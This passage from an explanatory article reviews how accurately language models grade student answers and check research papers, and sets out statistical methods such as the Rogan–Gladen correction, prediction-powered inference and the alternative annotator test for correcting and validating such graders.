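This assumes that real mistakes are as easy to find as the planted ones. It also assumes that the precision is the same for all papers, although each of the 60 sampled papers had at least one complaint that the checker had marked as potentially serious.

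The number of mistakes the checker reported per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices do not fully explain the increase, because the number also rose when the checker read only the first ten pages. But the number counts everything the checker flagged, so it would also rise if the checker raised more false alarms about recent papers.

For statistics, the main limitation is that Bianchi and colleagues told the checker to ignore subjective matters, including choices of experimental design. The 83.2% therefore describes complaints about things like a wrong formula or a table that does not match the text. It does not show that GPT-5 can reliably judge whether a study measured the right thing, used enough participants or chose a suitable comparison group.

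### Statistical checks of medical papers

Researchers have also begun to test models on medical papers, including 120 neurosurgery papers that one group searched for mathematical errors. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a South African study, compared four models with a trainee clinician-scientist who had training in biostatistics. It used 24 papers that bear on whether a virus related to one found in mice causes breast cancer in people. The models filled in a 77-item questionnaire about each paper, and the trainee answered the items about errors in the statistical analysis or the presentation of results.

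The trainee found four errors in the 24 papers, all in how the papers presented their results: a miscalculated percentage, two incorrect Venn diagrams and a wrong label in a table. Of these, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each found only the miscalculated percentage, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Nano found none. However, GPT-5 found three errors that the trainee had missed, Gemini 2.5 Pro found two and GPT-5 Nano found one. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Nano also reported errors that did not exist.

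GPT-5 and the trainee thus found four errors each, with only one in common. The overlap between two separate searches can be used to estimate how many errors both missed. GPT-5 found a quarter of the errors the trainee found. If it also found a quarter of all the errors, there were about 16 in total, of which the two searches together found seven. With counts this small, the estimate could be far off, because finding one error in four is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 81%. The method also underestimates the total if both searches tend to catch the same obvious mistakes.

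None of the trainee's four errors was an unsuitable test or an unjustified conclusion, so they provide no evidence on whether the models would notice either.

The study's results on contradictions are based on slightly larger numbers. The trainee identified 13, such as an inconsistency about which mice were used. When given the full papers, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each found one of the 13, and the other two models found none. The researchers then gave the models only the passages, figures and tables that contradicted each other.

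| Model | Found in full papers | Found in isolated passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0 of 13 | 9 of 13 |

The models could evidently recognise most of these contradictions but did not find them in a whole paper. The researchers attribute this to the limited amount of text that a model can process at once, but they had chosen models that could take in a whole paper together with the questionnaire, so this is only one possible explanation. With isolated passages, the models also did not have to decide which parts of the paper to compare, which is much of the work of finding a contradiction. The trainee had found a contradiction in every isolated passage, so the experiment did not measure how often the models would report contradictions in consistent passages.

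A program could collect the passages that ought to agree, such as every mention of the sample size, and give them to a model to compare. This should help with finding inconsistent numbers but not a missing control group, since there is no second passage to compare.

The models' overall ratings of the evidence in these papers were close to those of domain experts, even though the models missed most of the errors and contradictions that the trainee had found. A rating close to an expert's therefore doesn't show that a model noticed a paper's mistakes. The study's title refers to agreement on these overall ratings, and the researchers list appraising methods and detecting contradictions as weaknesses.

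### Judging research before anyone has done it

Reviewers also judge proposals, which have no results to check and often no agreed answer. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses conference reviewers' soundness scores as the standard for 1,099 machine-learning proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) instead includes only pairs of AI safety proposals where experienced researchers clearly and confidently preferred one over the other.

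On the 92 pairs in TASTE, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the test cannot rank the models precisely.

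## Checking a grader before use and correcting its results

Graders' accuracy varies so much between models, subjects and marking schemes that accuracy measured in one course is a poor guide to accuracy in another. Anyone relying on a grader therefore has to test it on the kind of answers it will mark. Suppose a statistics department has 10,000 student answers to questions like the workbook one and wants a model to pass or fail the reasoning in each.

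### Designing the test

The department should draw its test answers at random from the 10,000, because a person who picks them by hand may favour clear cases. At least two experts then mark each answer without seeing each other's marks or the model's. DeShong and colleagues propose a similar check as the last stage of their screening procedure, in which they would compare the model's agreement with the experts to the expert ceiling, but they have not carried it out. Once the experts have settled their disagreements, the department can count how many correct answers the model passes and how many wrong ones it fails.

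The number of wrong answers in the test limits what the department can learn. If the model fails 79 of 100 wrong answers, the usual 95% interval for its true rate is

0.79 ± 1.96 × √(0.79 × 0.21 / 100) = 0.79 ± 0.08

Halving that margin takes 400 wrong answers. Small tests can also make a grader look better than it is, since one that catches 30 errors out of 30 could still be missing about one in ten. The formula treats the answers as independent, but 100 wrong answers to the same two questions provide less information than 100 wrong answers to different questions.

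If only one answer in ten is wrong, experts have to mark about 1,000 to find 100 errors. Marking a larger share of the answers the model failed saves time but distorts the result. Suppose two-thirds of 10,000 answers are correct, and the model passes 95% of the correct answers and fails 50% of the wrong ones. It will pass 8,000 answers and fail 2,000. If experts mark 100 from each group, they will find about 21 wrong answers among the passes and 83 among the fails. The model will seem to catch 83 of 104 errors, or 80%, when it catches only half. The department can correct this by weighting each marked answer by the number of answers it represents, which is 80 for a pass and 20 for a fail.

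The test result applies only to the prompt the department tested. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the marked examples in a judge's prompt and found that the judge became more lenient when most of the examples were acceptable answers, but its agreement with people did not improve. Mostly unacceptable examples did not make it stricter, at least at the proportions tested. An instructor who adds a few examples of good answers to a prompt should therefore repeat the test, using answers that were not used in writing the new prompt.

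### Correcting a pass rate for the grader's errors

The department's model passes 80% of the answers, but only two-thirds are correct. If the department knows the model's error rates, it can recover the true figure from the earlier equation for a grader's pass rate y, where x is the true share of correct answers, a the share of correct answers passed and b the share of wrong answers failed:

y = ax + (1 − b)(1 − x)

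Multiplying out gives y = (a + b − 1)x + (1 − b), and solving for x gives

x = (y + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

With y = 0.80, a = 0.95 and b = 0.50, the formula gives 0.30/0.45, or about 67%. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

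The raw pass rate can be too high or too low, and is correct only when x = (1 − b)/(2 − a − b), which is 91% for this model. Below that level, the model accepts more wrong answers than it rejects correct ones, so the raw pass rate overstates how well the class did.

The corrected rate is less certain than the raw one, because a and b are themselves estimates. If n is the number of answers the model grades, and experts have marked m₁ correct answers and m₀ wrong ones, the variance is approximately

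[y(1 − y)/n + (1 − x)² b(1 − b)/m₀ + x² a(1 − a)/m₁] / (a + b − 1)²

With 100 expert-marked answers of each kind and 10,000 graded by the model, the margin of error is about ±10 percentage points. Having the model grade more answers hardly narrows it, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the expert-marked answers. Lee and colleagues add small adjustments for limited samples. In their simulations, the adjusted 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw pass rate almost never did.

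But if the experts marked 200 answers chosen at random and the department ignored the model, the margin would be only ±6.5 points. Lee and colleagues work out how accurate a grader must be for its corrected results to beat the same number of expert marks used alone. A grader that is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers has to be right more than about 85% of the time, even in the most favourable case, where half the answers are correct. None of the seven judges they tested on people's preferences between chatbot answers was good enough, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. The small model GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier set of comparisons.

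The correction is more useful when the department can reuse its expert marks. If next year's class is weaker, x will change, but the formula still works as long as a and b stay the same.

The same equation can help decide whether to accept a whole batch, as in *Noisy but Valid* (2026). Suppose the department will accept the batch only if fewer than 20% of the answers are wrong. Its model fails half of the wrong answers and 5% of the correct ones, so if exactly 20% were wrong, it would fail 14% of all the answers. The department can therefore accept the batch only if the share that the model fails is convincingly below 14%, after allowing for uncertainty in the model's error rates.

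### When the correction makes things worse

Error rates often change. Suppose the department uses the same grader to compare two AI tutors, A and B, whose answers are correct 60% and 65% of the time. The grader passes 95% of correct answers from both, but fails 50% of A's wrong answers and 60% of B's, perhaps because B's errors are less persuasive. It therefore passes 77% of A's answers and 75.75% of B's. Correcting both results with the error rates measured on A gives 60% for A and 57% for B, which wrongly ranks A above B.

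Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. Two judges marked the answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to exam-style questions. Fiedler summarised each judge's accuracy with Youden's J (a + b − 1), which is 0 for a grader that cannot tell correct answers from wrong ones.

| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
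|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |

In mathematics, the Gemma judge was about equally accurate on both models' answers. In biology, both judges were much less accurate on Gemma 3's answers. The Gemma judge may have scored a related model too leniently, but that can't fully explain the result, because the Mistral judge was also less accurate on those answers.

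Dividing by J magnifies any mismatch in the error rates, so a mismatch does more harm when the grader is poor. In Fiedler's simulations, when J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, correcting both with the first model's error rates gave a less accurate comparison than using the raw pass rates. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. The models should not share a correction if the interval excludes zero, though the rates may still differ if it includes zero. This check requires expert marks for every model, so sharing a correction then saves much less marking.

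Error rates can also differ between kinds of answer from the same model. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a version of the estimate that handles groups of answers separately. The department might group answers by whether the question is about calculation or interpretation.

If the formula gives an impossible result, the model's error rates have probably changed. For example, if the department's model passed only 45% of a new batch, the formula would give −11%, because a model that accepts half of all wrong answers should pass at least about half of any batch.

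### Combining many model grades with a few expert ones

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating a and b. It starts with the model's average grade on a large set of answers and adds the average difference between the experts' and the model's grades on a small random sample. If a pass is 1 and a fail is 0, mᵢ is the model's grade and eⱼ the experts', the estimate is

(1/N) Σ mᵢ + (1/n) Σ (eⱼ − mⱼ)

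N is the number of answers that only the model has graded, and n is the number that experts have also graded. Suppose the model passes 80% of the 10,000 answers. Of 200 other answers chosen at random from the same classes, the model passes 160 and the experts pass 134. The estimated pass rate is 0.80 + (0.67 − 0.80), or 67%.

A tuned version gives the model's grades less weight when they correlate weakly with the experts' grades. The table compares the methods for the department's model, with 10,000 model grades and 200 expert grades.

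| Method | 95% margin (points) | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' marks alone | ±6.5 | The marked answers are a random sample |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±9.8 | The model's error rates have not changed |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.0 | The marked answers are a random sample |
| Tuned version | ±5.6 | The marked answers are a random sample |

The choice of method depends on whether the department can get new expert marks. If only 40% of next year's answers are correct and the model's error rates stay the same, the model will pass 68%. The Rogan–Gladen formula corrects this to 40%, but subtracting last year's average difference of 13 points gives 55%. If the students' work stays the same but the model starts making different errors, both methods give wrong estimates because they rely on old marks. With a new random sample of expert marks, prediction-powered inference can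 correct for either change.

### How much expert marking a grader can save

The gain from ±6.5 to ±5.6 points is modest. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a large gain is often impossible. Let ρ be the correlation between the grader's pass/fail verdicts and the true ones. However many answers the grader marks, it can make a set of expert marks worth at most

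1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many. For the department's model, ρ² is 0.28 and the factor is 1.39, so 200 expert marks become as informative as about 278.

Their main result applies when a grader's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model's answers. In that case, ρ² is at most 0.5 and the factor is at most 2, so the grader can at best halve the number of expert marks needed.

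A high rate of agreement with the truth doesn't guarantee any saving in expert marking. Suppose a new model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a grader's verdicts are right 90 times. At best, the grader catches all 10 wrong answers and rejects 10 correct ones, so ρ² is 0.44 and the factor is 1.8. At worst, it passes all 100 answers and saves no expert marking.

Dorner and colleagues measured the possible savings on a multiple-choice exam and on people's preferences between chatbot answers. With pass/fail verdicts, the savings factor exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead raised the factor somewhat, but it stayed below 2 when the judge was weaker than the model it evaluated.

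The limit applies to methods that give the right answer on average and use a random sample of expert marks. It does not apply when checking is much easier than solving, because the grader can then be right more often than the model it marks. A good rubric could give the department's grader this advantage. If the grader makes only a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the limit could rise to 2/ε, or 8 if it makes a quarter as many.

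Without correction, a grader weaker than the models it marks can reverse their ranking. Suppose it marks an exam by comparing each answer with its own, and every model correctly answers all the questions the grader does. When a model also correctly answers a question the grader got wrong, the grader marks that answer wrong, so the best model gets the lowest score.

### The alternative annotator test

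These methods estimate an average, but a department may want to know whether a model can take the place of one of its markers. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for this:

1. At least three people mark the same random sample of answers. Between 50 and 100 answers are usually enough.
2. The tester leaves out one person and measures how closely that person's mark for each answer matches the others' marks. The tester then does the same for the model.
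3. The tester counts how often the model matches the others at least as well as the person does, and how often the person matches them at least as well as the model does. A tie counts for both.
4. A paired t-test checks whether the model's share is greater than the person's share minus an allowance ε, which reflects how much cheaper the model is. The suggested ε is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained markers such as students and 0.1 for crowd workers.
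5. The tester repeats this for every person and adjusts for having run several related tests.
6. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Suppose three experts give an answer 2, 3 and 5, and the model gives it 3. The tester leaves out each expert in turn and checks whether the model's mark or that expert's mark is closer to the other two experts' marks. The model's mark is closer when the expert who gave 2 or 5 is left out, and it ties when the expert who gave 3 is left out. For numerical marks, the ideal grader under this test gives the average of the experts' marks, even if no expert would defend that average.

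For nine of ten collections of human judgments, at least one of six models passed the test with some form of prompt. A model that passed on one criterion could still fail on another. On images of skin lesions, all the models that could read images passed on features involving colour but did poorly on those involving shape. The department should therefore test calculation and interpretation separately.

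If the department accepts the allowance, a pass supports using the tested model and prompt on similar answers in place of another marker of the same kind. It does not show that the model is more accurate than the experts or that any single mark is right. The suggested allowance is largest for experts, whose time costs the most, so a model can pass while being noticeably worse than they are. A pass means less when the human markers often disagree with each other, and Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well the markers agree and to describe them.

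The test can also miss rare errors. Suppose 5 of 100 answers misread the p-value, and three experts catch all five while the model accepts all 100 answers. When one expert is left out, the model matches the other two as well as that expert does on 95 answers, and the expert matches them at least as well as the model does on all 100. The two shares differ by 0.05, which is within the allowance of 0.2, so the test counts the model as beating all three experts even though it found none of the errors. A similar problem arose with ratings of whether summaries were consistent with their source. People gave 89% of the summaries the top score, and a small Mistral model that also gave mostly top scores did best on the test's measure. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight. The department could also report results separately for the answers that its experts failed.

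*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version that works when different people have marked different answers. The test repeatedly draws a panel of human marks for each answer, replaces one with the model's mark and measures how much agreement changes. By default, it allows disagreement to rise by up to 10%. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 with the best of five prompting methods for each model. The higher figure may be somewhat optimistic, since trying five methods gives a model more chances to pass. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human markers agree at least fairly well. Even then, a model that shared the markers' misconceptions about p-values would pass more easily than one that corrected them.

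### Panels and repeated runs

Averaging several grades can make a grader steadier. If each grader's random errors have variance s² and any two graders' errors have correlation r, the variance of the average of n grades is

s² [r + (1 − r)/n]

With r = 0.5, averaging three graders reduces the variance by a third, and averaging even a hundred reduces it less than averaging two independent ones. High correlations are plausible, since the scores of two of the judges in the Leeds experiment correlated at 0.851. A panel's average also keeps any bias that its members share, just as the average of repeated marks from one model keeps that model's bias.

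The evidence for using a panel of models as judges is mixed. DeShong and colleagues cite a study in which a panel of small models from different families matched human ratings more closely than one large model did. In experiments by Calderon and colleagues, combining models and prompts did no better than putting four marked examples in a single model's prompt.

Comparing judges helps find faults that they don't share. In the dental-coaching study, one commercial judge reported invented content that no other judge found. A department can likewise have a person check the answers on which its models disagree. It should add a random sample of the answers that every model passed, because any errors that all the models missed will be among those answers. It should also test the panel's final verdicts against the experts', as it would a single grader's.

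### Criteria that are easy to check

A model can agree closely with people when the criteria leave little room for judgement. The benchmark *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) tested AI agents on office and software tasks, such as repairing a bibliography. Two experts broke complicated requirements into single checks with explicit pass and fail conditions, and GPT-5.5 decided whether an agent's work passed each check.

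The researchers compared two runs of GPT-5.5 with human judgments on 941 decisions from 50 tasks. The model and the human disagreed on 3.6% of decisions in one run and 3.4% in the other, and the two runs disagreed with each other on 3.3%. Kappa was between 0.90 and 0.91. The published figures imply that roughly a quarter of the decisions were failures, whereas nearly everything passed in the test that produced 97% agreement among the law students. Even if every disagreement was a failure that GPT-5.5 missed, the model would have caught about 85% of the failures.

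All 941 decisions concerned work by one agent, Claude Opus 4.8. Li and colleagues do not report how closely two people would have agreed on those decisions. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 replaced GPT-5.5 as the judge, it ranked three agents in the same order but marked more strictly. Claude Opus 4.8, with written guidance, met every requirement for the finished work on 30% of tasks, down from 52% under GPT-5.5. A department that changed its grading model between years could see a similar fall even if its students' work was just as good.
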